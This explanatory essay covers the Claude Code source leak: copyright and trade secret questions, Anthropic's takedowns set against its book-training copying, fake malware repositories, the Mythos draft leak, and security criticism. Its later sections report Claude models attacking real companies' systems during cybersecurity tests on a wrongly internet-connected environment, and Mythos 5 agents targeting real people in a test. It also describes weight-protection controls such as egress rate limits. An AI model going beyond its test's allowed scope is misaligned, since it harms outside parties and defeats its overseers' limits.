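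Another appeals court ruled for a man who had assembled a set of maps and given a printer detailed instructions, because the printer had only carried them out mechanically. An engineer who tells Claude to rename a variable or swap two particular lines has a similar claim to the result. Most work with a coding agent falls between these cases.

### A function, a file and the whole program

Suppose an engineer asks Claude for a function that shows a token count in short form, so that 12,500 becomes 12.5k. Claude writes:

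```
function shortCount(n: number): string {
  return n < 1000 ? String(n) : (n / 1000).toFixed(1) + "k";
}
```

The engineer supplied the purpose and one example, and Claude chose the name and wrote the code. In the Copyright Office's view, this function has no author, so anyone may copy it. Even if a person had written it, it might get little protection, because there are few sensible ways to write something so simple.

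If the engineer had instead pasted in 40 lines of her own code and asked Claude to tidy them, copyright would still cover whatever remained recognisably hers. The same applies to the English instructions that Claude Code sends to the model, which are among the most valuable parts of the source. Anthropic could claim copyright in those its staff wrote, but it has not said which they are.

A file that a person has substantially revised gets partial protection. Sookman (2025) quotes the Office's guidance that a person can gain copyright by modifying AI-generated material, if the changes are creative enough in themselves. Say Claude generates 300 lines for saving and reopening sessions, and an engineer rewrites 120 of them in her own way. The copyright would cover only her 120 lines, so a rival would infringe it by copying the whole file but not by copying only the other 180.

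Corrections needed to fix a bug would add little to a copyright claim, because they leave no room for creative choice. Such revisions may also be rare in the leaked code, since Cherny says he no longer edits by hand.

The closest precedent for the program as a whole is the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Its author, Kristina Kashtanova, wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures alongside it, but not the pictures themselves. Anthropic could likewise claim copyright in its staff's choices about which modules to include and how to organise them across 1,900 files. The law firm Vorys lists such selection and arrangement, along with human edits, among the few parts of a vibe-coded program that copyright might still protect.

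Such a claim would be narrow. It would help against someone who copied most of the program with its structure intact, as people did on GitHub, but not against someone who took a few files. A court would also disregard any arrangement dictated by function, and Claude may have chosen much of the folder structure itself.

### Registration and proof

Copyright begins when a person creates the work, so Anthropic did not need to register Claude Code to own it or to send a takedown notice. An American company generally must register a work before it can sue, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has registered Claude Code.

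An applicant for copyright registration must exclude AI-generated material from the claim if there is more than a trivial amount of it. The US Copyright Office says a brief statement is enough, without exact proportions or a list of tools. It also says it has registered thousands of works made using AI. For a program about 90% written by Claude, Anthropic would probably have to exclude "AI-generated code" and claim the human-written code, human revisions, and the selection and arrangement of the whole.

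Leaving out that statement would be risky. In its brief, the Office cites a New Mexico case in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. Cherny's posts would make it hard for Anthropic to claim it didn't know about Claude's role.

In a lawsuit, Anthropic would have to prove that it owned a valid copyright and that the defendant had copied parts the copyright covers. If Anthropic had registered the code within five years of publication, the court would presume that the copyright was valid and that the facts on the registration certificate were true, unless the defendant produced evidence against them. The presumption would not cover code that Anthropic had excluded from the registration.

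Anthropic's burden would then depend on how much the defendant had copied. A complete copy would contain every human-written line in the program, so Anthropic would only have to identify a reasonable number of them. If the defendant had copied three files, Anthropic would have to show what people had contributed to those three.

Claude Code's session transcripts might help Anthropic prove human authorship, since they could show whether an engineer dictated a function or merely asked for one. The defendant could demand the same transcripts and might find that most of the prompts were short.

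### The argument that Anthropic owns little

wshoffner.dev, whose author says he is not a lawyer, makes the argument most forcefully. People at Anthropic designed the program, but copyright does not protect designs or ideas. Copyright does protect the particular code, but Anthropic says that Claude wrote it. The company would then have authored only what it cannot own. The law firm Bean Kinney also thinks Anthropic may have difficulty establishing human authorship if the leaked source is largely AI-written.

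*S.O.S. v. Payday* supports this argument, but under the Altai test, copyright may also protect part of a program's detailed design. An engineer who works out that design may have authored some of the program, even if Claude writes each function.

wshoffner.dev also claims that Anthropic's publicity closed the opening that *Thaler* had left for AI-assisted work. A court could certainly consider Cherny's statements. But "100% written by Claude" says nothing about how detailed the instructions were, and a judge with access to the transcripts would have better evidence than a post on X.

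Anthropic could also challenge the Copyright Office's view of prompts. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A court might decide that an engineer who spends a day correcting and redirecting Claude is an author in the ordinary sense. *S.O.S.* would still be an obstacle in California. However, the woman in that case wrote no code and knew no programming language, while Anthropic's engineers can read what Claude produces and order precise changes to it.

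O'Reilly, the technology publisher, asks whether a company can send a takedown notice for code that copyright may not protect. If copyright covers none of the code, the notice has no basis. But a complete copy of Claude Code very probably contained some human-written code or prompts, and copyright in those would be enough to support a notice. Anthropic could also honestly believe that it owned them, and the law penalises only knowing misrepresentation. Mondaq similarly concludes that Anthropic may hold a copyright, but "with significant caveats".

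Anthropic therefore probably has a copyright that it could enforce against complete copies, but that would be much weaker against partial copies and weakest against rewrites such as claw-code, whose developers took mainly the design. Those developers face the same difficulty, because AI agents wrote their code too. If nobody owns the copyright in that code, anyone can copy it without following the terms of an open-source licence.

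wshoffner.dev speculates that the problem might even spread to Claude's weights, if Claude wrote the software that trained them. This does not follow. Copyright depends on who authored a work, not on who made the tools, and a novelist would not lose her rights because an AI system had written her word processor. The weights have a more direct problem, which is that an automatic training process sets their values.

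Whether AI-written code can be copyrighted matters to the software industry well beyond this leak. Jahner (2026) reports in *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software’s Thin Copyright Shield* that such code has raised the question of whether the law needs a new form of intellectual property. Creating one would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

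Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for a work's creation as its author. Protection lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, compared with the author's lifetime plus 70 years for ordinary works.

With most AI tools, it is debatable whether that person is the tool's maker or its user. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma* (2006), the High Court credited the images in a video game to its programmer, not the player. The distinction hardly matters for Claude Code, since Anthropic both made Claude and employed the people who prompted it. Cherny's claim that Claude wrote everything could help Anthropic in a British court, although it is the claim that hurts the company most in the United States.

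It is unclear how the British rule fits with the Act's requirement that a literary work, including a computer program, be original. British courts now take this to mean that the work is its author's own intellectual creation, a test that is hard to apply when there was no human author. In a consultation that began in December 2024, the government raised the possibility of legislating to abolish the protection for computer-generated works.

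The European Union has no equivalent. Its Software Directive protects a program if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and the EU's Court of Justice looks for free and creative choices by that author. In a 2010 case about user interfaces, the court added that elements dictated by their technical function do not qualify. An engineer's detailed instructions might count if they left visible creative choices in the code, but a bare request for a feature probably would not. EU law would probably treat Claude Code much as American law would, protecting the human contributions and little of the rest.

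### What trade secret law and contracts could still protect

Trade secret law does not require a human author. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Before the leak, Anthropic could have claimed unreleased features and engineers' comments as trade secrets, but not anything a customer could easily read in the bundle.

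Publishing the source map badly damaged Anthropic's trade secret claim. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, by The Innovation Attorney, considers the claim "severely compromised" because Anthropic itself failed to keep the code secret. According to wshoffner.dev, an opponent would also point to the exposed Mythos announcement. The law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones, so one mistake would not necessarily defeat the claim, but the earlier leak of Claude Code's source in 2025 would make this defence harder.

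Accidentally disclosing a trade secret does not always end its protection at once. The federal statute also covers people who disclose or use a secret when they know, or should know, that they obtained it by accident or mistake. Anthropic might have had a claim against some of the first people to spread the code, since it was plainly not meant to be public.

That claim weakened as the code spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a dispute over software for unlocking DVDs, a California appeals court found that the information had probably lost its secrecy because it had spread so widely online before the owner could get an injunction. Claude Code's source had tens of thousands of forks within days. A court would be very unlikely to order a developer who read it months later to stop using what they had learned.

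Anthropic keeps its rights in material the source map did not contain. Claude's weights, the code on Anthropic's servers and the program's change history can still be trade secrets, and employees remain bound by any confidentiality agreements that cover them.

Contracts also apply regardless of who wrote the code, but only to people who have agreed to them. A customer who used Claude to turn the leaked source into a rival agent might breach Anthropic's ban on building competing products with its services. Reading a published source file would less clearly breach the ban on reverse engineering. A developer who downloaded the code from GitHub without ever signing up for Claude would have broken no agreement with Anthropic.

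Even against a customer, Anthropic's terms offer limited remedies. Anthropic could close the account or sue for damages, but it could not use the terms to make GitHub remove a copy. American courts also disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying, so a defendant could argue that Anthropic was using its terms to restrict copying that copyright law allows.

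## Whether Anthropic's takedowns contradict its position on AI training

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books to train Claude. When Anthropic sent a copyright takedown notice over its leaked code in March 2026, critics accused it of a double standard. In *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore accepted that the company had the right to send the notice but called the hypocrisy "plain to see". Ratner made the same accusation in a newsletter article, *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*.

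As an argument, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic copied other people's books without permission to train Claude, and argued in court that copyright law allowed it.
2. Anthropic then used copyright law to stop other people from copying its code without permission.
3. The two kinds of copying do not differ in any way that matters.
4. Anthropic therefore applies one rule to other people's work and another to its own.

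Nobody disputes what Anthropic did, so the charge of contradiction depends on whether copying works to train AI is like copying the leaked code. Ball (2026) notes in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that a company can deny infringement in one dispute and allege it in another without contradicting itself, as musicians and record companies often do.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated copies of books from sites such as LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought millions of used printed books, cut out the pages and scanned them.

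In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning it used the books for a new purpose. He compared training to human learning: "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts". He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently, leaving the claims over those books for a trial. Anthropic had argued that the source of a copy should not matter if the eventual use was fair. Alsup replied that this would let an AI company pirate anything without ever having to show that it had used the copies only for a fair purpose.

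Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), an announcement by the authors' lawyers. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book, which implies that the settlement covers about 500,000 books, far fewer than Anthropic downloaded. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

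In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay but did not admit wrongdoing. Live in the Future's blog post *Anthropic Trained on Everyone's Copyright* incorrectly states that a court ordered the company to pay damages. The settlement left Alsup's ruling on training intact, although Silicon Canals points out that the ruling does not bind other courts.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge ruled for an AI company the same month but said such copying would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* adds that the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

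### The ROSS ruling

The first federal appeals court to rule on copying for AI training decided against ROSS, the startup that had copied, though the case was very different. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, with questions based on thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries, written by Westlaw's editors, of the points of law in a court opinion.

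On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing court opinions and created no new expression. The trial judge had made the same reservation in 2025, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today", as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported.

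Neither judge decided whether training generative AI is fair use, and the reasoning in ROSS could still affect companies like Anthropic. ROSS had argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), says the court looked at what the finished product was for. Westlaw and ROSS both helped people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because they were easier.

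Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a threat to generative AI companies. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

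Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) identified differences that could matter in those cases. ROSS competed more directly with the owner of the material than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do, which helps the larger companies. But the material ROSS copied was also less creative. The court thought the factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured ROSS, and Anthropic could not make that argument about novels.

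A federal judge in New York will soon consider the question for generative AI in combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies say their models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say the companies copied works without a licence to build competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. Anthropic's position on training is therefore a reasonable legal argument supported by one district court ruling, but it is not settled law.

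### Training on a work and republishing it

Courts deciding fair use consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The main reply to the charge of contradiction is that training on a work and republishing it differ in purpose and market effect.

If Anthropic trains Claude on a detective novel, Claude learns patterns of language from it and a vast number of other texts, and somebody may later use Claude to draft a letter to a landlord. Anyone who wants to read the novel still has to get a copy. But a GitHub repository with the leaked source gives every visitor the whole program, word for word. Alsup's ruling would not protect somebody who posted the novel online, and Anthropic's defense of its training did not depend on a right to do that.

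The point about markets is weaker for Claude Code than for a novel. Anthropic sold access to Claude, not the source code, so anyone who ran an exact copy of the program with Claude would still have had to pay for the model. Anthropic stood to lose more from rivals who studied its methods, which copyright does not protect. Some people copied the code for research, and they would have a respectable fair use argument for keeping a private copy, but republishing all of it for anyone to use is much harder to justify.

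Live in the Future argues that if a model may learn patterns from a book and express them differently, a programmer may learn from Claude Code's source and write a new version in Python. This is broadly right, although a rewrite can infringe if it follows the original too closely, as can a model's output. Anthropic has so far acted consistently with this principle, since it does not appear to have taken action against claw-code. Trying to suppress programs or articles by people who had merely learned from the leak would have been a much clearer contradiction.

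### Anthropic's argument about pirated copies

Ball finds that the takedowns partly contradict what Anthropic argued about the pirated books in *Bartz*. By that reasoning, a rival that downloaded the leaked source from GitHub and used it to train a coding model would not have infringed copyright, even though whoever uploaded the file had no right to share it. Ball concludes that the leak forced Anthropic to adopt "close to the opposite position".

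Calling the takedowns a contradiction overstates the conflict. Anthropic's argument would have excused a company that downloads pirated copies for training, but not a site that distributes them. The takedown notice targeted repositories distributing the code, so a lawyer could defend both positions. Ball himself writes that the contradiction would be greater if Anthropic acted against a company for using the leaked material to improve its models. No such action appears to have become public by December 2026.

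The comparison is still awkward for Anthropic, because people on GitHub did to it roughly what the uploaders of pirated books had done to authors, and Anthropic had benefited from those uploads. Landymore reports that when Pirate Library Mirror launched, Anthropic's cofounder Ben Mann sent employees a link with the message "just in time!!!" If publishers had been able to shut down the pirate libraries as quickly as Anthropic removed copies from GitHub, the company could not have built its collection from them.

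### Consent and bargaining power

A critic can accept the legal distinction and still object that Anthropic had a choice it did not give to authors. Anthropic chose to keep its source code private, and when the code leaked, it got copies removed from GitHub with a single notice. Anthropic did not ask authors before copying their books, and they could not refuse because they did not know about it. In a 2024 planning document about scanning printed books, Anthropic wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this".

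The authors also had a slower remedy. A takedown notice can get a pirated copy removed from a public site if the host cooperates, but it can't be used against a private library on Anthropic's computers. The authors had to sue, and final approval of the settlement came about two years later. The settlement was worth roughly $3,000 per book, so few of them could have afforded to bring such a case alone. One of their lawyers, Rachel Geman, said "rightsholders came together to call foul", according to Lieff Cabraser.

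Anthropic could afford to pay for its copying afterwards. The settlement equals 5% of the $30 billion it raised in February 2026, and it is paying in four instalments. ROSS, a much smaller company, shut down its service in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, because of legal costs.

Anthropic could reply that the law does not require consent for every kind of copying. If training is fair use, authors never had the right to forbid it, just as Anthropic has no right to forbid people from using methods they learned from the leak. Anthropic also paid for the printed books it scanned. Critics who welcomed the GitHub copies but called AI training theft also have a double standard. The writer Cory Doctorow does not, because he objects to the takedown procedure no matter who uses it. On his blog, Pluralistic (2026), he called such a takedown notice a "copyright-based censorship demand".

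Live in the Future calls the irony "structural, not hypocritical". That is fair to the extent that the inequality comes from the law, which gave Anthropic a fast procedure against copies on GitHub while giving authors only a slow one against Anthropic. But Anthropic chose to download pirated books when it could have bought copies, as it later did.

### The comparison with distillation

Distillation tests Anthropic's consistency better than the takedowns do, because in that case Anthropic objects to copying for training and has written code to hinder it. It accused Alibaba-linked operators of using fake accounts, allegedly to get Claude's replies to train a model, much as Anthropic had wanted the books. Anthropic therefore cannot justify this objection by saying that the operators were republishing its work.

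| Copying | Who objected | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training Claude on books | Authors | Fair use, according to one district court |
| Keeping a library of pirated books | Authors | Not excused by the court, then settled |
| Posting Claude Code's source on GitHub | Anthropic | Probably infringing for complete copies, but untested in court |
| Training rival models on Claude's output | Anthropic | Against Anthropic's terms, with a doubtful copyright claim |

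Anthropic's best reply is that its customers agree not to use Claude to build competing products, whereas Anthropic had no such agreement with the people who wrote the pirated books. A company can consistently believe that copyright permits training on a text and that a contract forbids it. The alleged fake accounts also strengthen Anthropic's case. According to Brinsa, ROSS employees had tried to get into Westlaw while hiding who they worked for, and the court counted this against ROSS to whatever extent good faith matters in fair use.

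But this reply depends on how the rival obtained the text, which Anthropic had told Alsup should not matter for pirated books. This is not a strict legal contradiction, because Anthropic's argument in *Bartz* was only about copyright. Still, Anthropic expects others to respect limits on access to its work after it ignored limits on access to authors' work. Its copyright claim is also weaker than a novelist's, because Claude wrote the text.

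Anthropic could instead object to distillation because the rival is building a replacement for Claude, as ROSS tried to build a replacement for Westlaw. That principle would be consistent if Claude replaced none of the works it learned from. Claude is a poor substitute for a particular detective novel, but it can answer many of the questions for which people used to buy a programming manual. The publishers suing OpenAI make a similar complaint about its products.

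Taking down complete copies is therefore legally consistent with Anthropic's position on AI training, but the criticism about consent is still valid, and distillation is the best example. Anthropic wants to decide who may train a model on Claude's output, but it did not let authors decide whether it could train Claude on their books. It could answer this criticism by asking authors for permission and agreeing on a price before it uses their work.

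## Malicious copies and the scrutiny of Anthropic's security

*Weaponizing Trust Signals*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes how criminals exploited interest in the leaked source by setting up fake GitHub repositories that offered a "leaked" copy of Claude Code. The first repository appeared by April 1, within about a day of the leak, and anyone who ran the download installed malware.

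### How the fake copies worked

Someone who searched for "leaked Claude Code source" could find a malicious repository near the top of Google's results. The page promised the source code and "unlocked enterprise features", and showed an image that looked like a download button. The download was a compressed archive of 78 to 167 MB. Trend Micro thinks the size made it look like real software and helped it get past some automated scanners.

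The archive contained a Windows program with a name like `ClaudeCode_x64.exe`, whereas real source code consists of text files. When a victim ran the program, it hid its window and quit if it found signs that it was on a security researcher's test machine. Otherwise it turned off much of Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus software, and installed two pieces of malware.

The first, Vidar, stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in the browser, and session tokens, which can let a thief into an account without a password. The second, GhostSocks, sent the criminals' internet traffic through the victim's computer, so it seemed to come from an ordinary household. Developers are attractive targets because a stolen token may also give access to their employer's code or servers.

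Trend Micro believes the same group had been running the scheme since February, distributing the same malware under the names of more than 25 products, including GitHub Copilot and a YouTube downloader. The criminals didn't need the leaked source to do this. The leak gave them another name to use, and some of the victims might otherwise have fallen for a different one.

Trend Micro also scanned 104 repositories that were created within seven days of the leak and matched related keywords, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. A single repository near the top of the search results can still reach many people. Trend Micro did not estimate the number of victims.

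Other attackers targeted people who had found the real source. The code refers to internal Anthropic packages, and when a developer tries to compile it, npm may search for those names in the public registry. According to The Hacker News (2026), one npm user published packages under such names, apparently to gain access to those developers' computers.

In *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker*, the security company Xygeni reports finding npm packages that somebody had built from the leaked source. The packages worked as a coding agent, which made the trap harder to notice, but one component contained code for sending the user's traffic through an attacker's server. A coding agent's traffic includes prompts and the contents of project files, so the attacker could presumably have read both.

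Researchers also looked for flaws in Claude Code itself. Trend Micro reports that a critical flaw became public within days of the leak. GitLab lists a later flaw, not linked to the leaked source, that Anthropic fixed through automatic updates.

### Whether the axios attack reached Claude Code users

An unrelated attack on npm happened the same night. Attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used package for sending web requests, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026). They published two versions of the package that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. Snyk, a security company, reports that the first appeared at 00:21 UTC on March 31 and that npm had removed both by 03:29.

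VentureBeat and The Hacker News warned that anyone who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm during those three hours might also have installed the trojan. The Hacker News advised these users to replace all their passwords and keys. The warning was almost certainly wrong, but the advice was sensible at the time because Claude Code uses axios.

When a developer installs a package, npm also downloads the other packages named in its manifest, a file that describes the package. The manifest for version 2.1.41 of Claude Code listed only optional packages, for handling images, and the one for version 2.1.88 very probably did too. Anthropic builds axios into the Claude Code bundle, so users get whichever copy Anthropic had when it made the release. Tianzhou therefore concluded in *The 65 Open Source Packages That Power Claude Code* that users were probably safe and that the risk fell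 on Anthropic's build system.

The timing also removes most of that risk. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 at 22:36 UTC on March 30, an hour and 45 minutes before the first malicious version of axios appeared. VentureBeat reversed the order when it wrote that the malware appeared hours before the source map. The next release of Claude Code came about 20 hours after npm removed the malware, so it could have contained the trojan only if Anthropic's build system had saved a copy before the removal. There is no evidence that it did. Chaofan Shou's post about the leak also came after the removal, so people who rushed to compile the source missed the malicious versions.

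### The earlier leak of the Mythos draft

Anthropic was already dealing with another leak. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files connected with the company's blog had been publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos.

The files were in a content management system, the software a company uses to store and publish its website's content. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a developer's reconstruction, identifies it as Sanity, a commercial service. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. An unfinished draft did not appear on Anthropic's website, but anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve it without logging in.

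Most of the files seemed to be leftover images such as banners and logos. Others gave details of a private retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, and the title of one image referred to an employee's parental leave. The most important file, the draft announcement, described Mythos as larger and more capable than Opus, Anthropic's top tier of models at the time, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it a "step change" in capability.

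According to Quartz, the draft used both "Claude Mythos" and "Capybara" for what appeared to be one model. Readers found the name Capybara five days later in the Claude Code source, beside the false-claims rates. The draft is better evidence of what Capybara was than VentureBeat's description of it as a variant of Claude 4.6.

Accounts differ on who found the files. Quartz credits Nolan and says that two researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, assessed the files at Fortune's request. Fortune (2026) says that Paz and Pauwels each found them separately.

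| | Mythos draft | Claude Code source |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Uploaded files were public unless somebody made them private | The npm package included a source map |
| Content | Close to 3,000 website files, including the draft | About 1,900 source files |
| Discoverer | Nolan, Paz and Pauwels, in some order | Chaofan Shou |
| Response | Anthropic closed public access after Fortune contacted it | Anthropic withdrew the release and sent a takedown notice |
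| Anthropic's explanation | "Human error in the CMS configuration" | "A release packaging issue caused by human error" |

The causes are similar. Both npm and the content system published any file that nobody had excluded, so forgetting to protect a file had no visible effect until an outsider noticed.

The leaks ended differently partly because of how Anthropic learned of them. Fortune contacted the company before publishing, which gave Anthropic time to close the system, although a copy of the draft still ended up in a public archive. Shou, by contrast, announced his discovery on X with a link to the code. A private warning might have let Anthropic withdraw the package before thousands of people copied it, but someone else could have found the map in the meantime.

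### Criticism of Anthropic's release process

Paz, who had reviewed the Mythos files, also criticised Anthropic over the source code leak, saying that it seemed to lack the series of checks large companies use. Anthropic had at least one such check in version 2.1.41, whose manifest contained a short script that blocked unauthorised publishing and displayed the message "Direct publishing is not allowed". If the script was still in place in March, it supports Anthropic's reply that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards. But the script checked only whether a release was authorised, not which files it contained, so it would not have blocked the source map.

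On the day of the leak, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, described that month's problems at Anthropic as a systemic signal. According to VentureBeat, it wrote that the gap between what Anthropic's products could do and how carefully the company operated should make customers rethink how they judge suppliers of AI coding tools. Gartner advised customers to ask for a documented plan for handling incidents and a public record of uptime, and to be able to switch suppliers within 30 days.

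Some of the evidence for a pattern is stronger than the rest. VentureBeat counts more than a dozen incidents in March, for which Anthropic had published one post-mortem, and notes that outside monitors detected outages 15 to 30 minutes before Anthropic's status page showed them. Outages don't expose secrets, so they reveal little about how the company protects its code. Gartner's more damaging point was that exposed source maps are a well-known problem that standard security tools can catch. The February 2025 leak is further evidence of a pattern.

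VentureBeat also connects the leak with the pace of releases, since Anthropic published over a dozen versions of Claude Code in March. Each release was another chance to make a mistake. If a manual step goes wrong once in 200 releases, a team that publishes twice a year will probably never see the error, but a team that publishes 12 times a month should expect it about every 17 months.

*Anthropic's Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also called for stricter control of releases and said the mass takedowns had failed to contain the damage. Anthropic told VentureBeat that the takedown reached more repositories than it intended because the one it had named was "part of a fork network connected to our own public Claude Code repo". This confirms the most likely explanation for the removal of legitimate forks, but it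 also means Anthropic made a second avoidable mistake within two days.

News reports focused on the contrast between the leak and Anthropic's reputation. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*, Ghaffary and Anderson wrote that the leak raised questions about the security of a company that had built its brand on safety. Axios made the same point. Anthropic's security is a fair subject for criticism because a developer that warns of dangerous models also has to keep other people from stealing them. However, a packaging error does not affect how models behave, which is largely what AI safety is about.

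### Congress and the planned share offering

On April 2, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), he asked about the leaks, the risk of further attacks from outside and the malicious use of Claude. He also asked why the company had loosened some of its internal safety policies.

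Gottheimer opened by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and objected to the Trump administration's decision to bar Claude from government contracts. He was concerned because Claude had become important to national security. "If it is replicated," he wrote, "we sacrifice the competitive edge we have worked so diligently to maintain".

This overstates what the leak made possible. A rival could use the source to build a harness like Claude Code, but could not replicate Claude without the weights. Gottheimer had better grounds for raising distillation by Chinese companies and the hacking operation the year before in which a group backed by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude, though neither depended on the leaked code.

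Axios reported that Anthropic replied with the statement it had given on the day of the leak. In a later press release from his office, Rep. Gottheimer praised Anthropic for acting on a different request, which was to drop terms in a confidentiality agreement that kept organisations from sharing information about security flaws.

The leaks also came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which Axios reported was preparing to go public. VentureBeat, citing the Wall Street Journal, mentioned a possible offering in 2026 and a valuation of $380 billion. Neither outlet reported that the leak had delayed the plan or lowered the price, and Axios predicted that it "won't sink Anthropic". Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe their main risks to investors, so the leaks may matter more as a risk to disclose than as a direct loss.

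### What the leaks show about the protection of weights

Claude's weights are worth far more to a thief than the source code of Claude Code. A rival or a hostile government with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run Claude without paying Anthropic or being monitored by it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protection for the weights of its most capable models. Two people had to approve access, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers but did not promise to stop a government that made stealing the weights a priority.

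The limit on speed works because model weights are very large. If they take up 1 TB and data can leave at 1 MB per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. At that speed, a file the size of the leaked source map would get out in one minute.

A single mistake like the one on March 31 therefore could not have published the weights. The two-person rule is also close to what Paz found missing from the release process. Anthropic had evidently decided that its weights needed more protection than its releases. That was reasonable, but the releases still needed more protection than they had.

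Similar leaks at other companies also suggest caution about drawing broad conclusions from this one. Nolan notes that Apple, known for its secrecy, exposed the names of new iPhones in a public file in 2018. In late 2025 it released a redesigned App Store website with debugging files that let anyone read the site's code. VentureBeat describes this as the same mistake Anthropic made and adds that Persona, which verifies identities for other businesses, had made it too. Google has left internal documents at public addresses, and outside firms' misconfigured servers have exposed data about Tesla vehicles. The App Store leak reveals little about how Apple guards the encryption keys for its phones, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's model weights.

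The leaks are still some evidence of a problem, though weak. Two people can approve a request without reading it, just as one person can skip a step in a release, and strict rules depend on the habits of the staff who apply them. Outsiders could see the leaks because the files were public, but they can't see how well Anthropic follows its rules for the weights, and a theft might stay hidden for a long time. An independent audit would be much better evidence than the leaks or Anthropic's assurances.

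### Test systems connected to the internet

A more serious configuration error became known in the summer of 2026. Claude models had attacked the systems of real companies during cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, Anthropic explained that it and Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic added that they were running without the safeguards it applies to public versions.

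CFO Dive quoted Anthropic as writing that it needed to design test environments better and monitor the results more closely. Anthropic also thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the test. A disconnected network would have prevented the attacks regardless of the prompt, though a clearer prompt might well help.

Greg Casar and his colleagues demanded the logs of the incidents and asked why Irregular had failed to detect them, according to his office's announcement. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a follow-up letter, Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether it would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no recurrence. Few companies could honestly guarantee this, but Anthropic could have answered his other outstanding question, about when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders and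 to the people affected.

Of the later incidents, this one most resembles the March leaks, because people again left something open that they believed was closed. The consequences were worse because the error harmed outsiders as well as Anthropic. The problem was not unique to Anthropic. On July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test.

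### Email addresses sent to websites

In November, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had sent some users' email addresses to outside websites. A user had reported it on GitHub on November 5, saying that he now received dozens of scam emails a day. The transmissions are well documented, but Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code : Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail*, points out that nobody has established a link between the scam emails and Claude Code.

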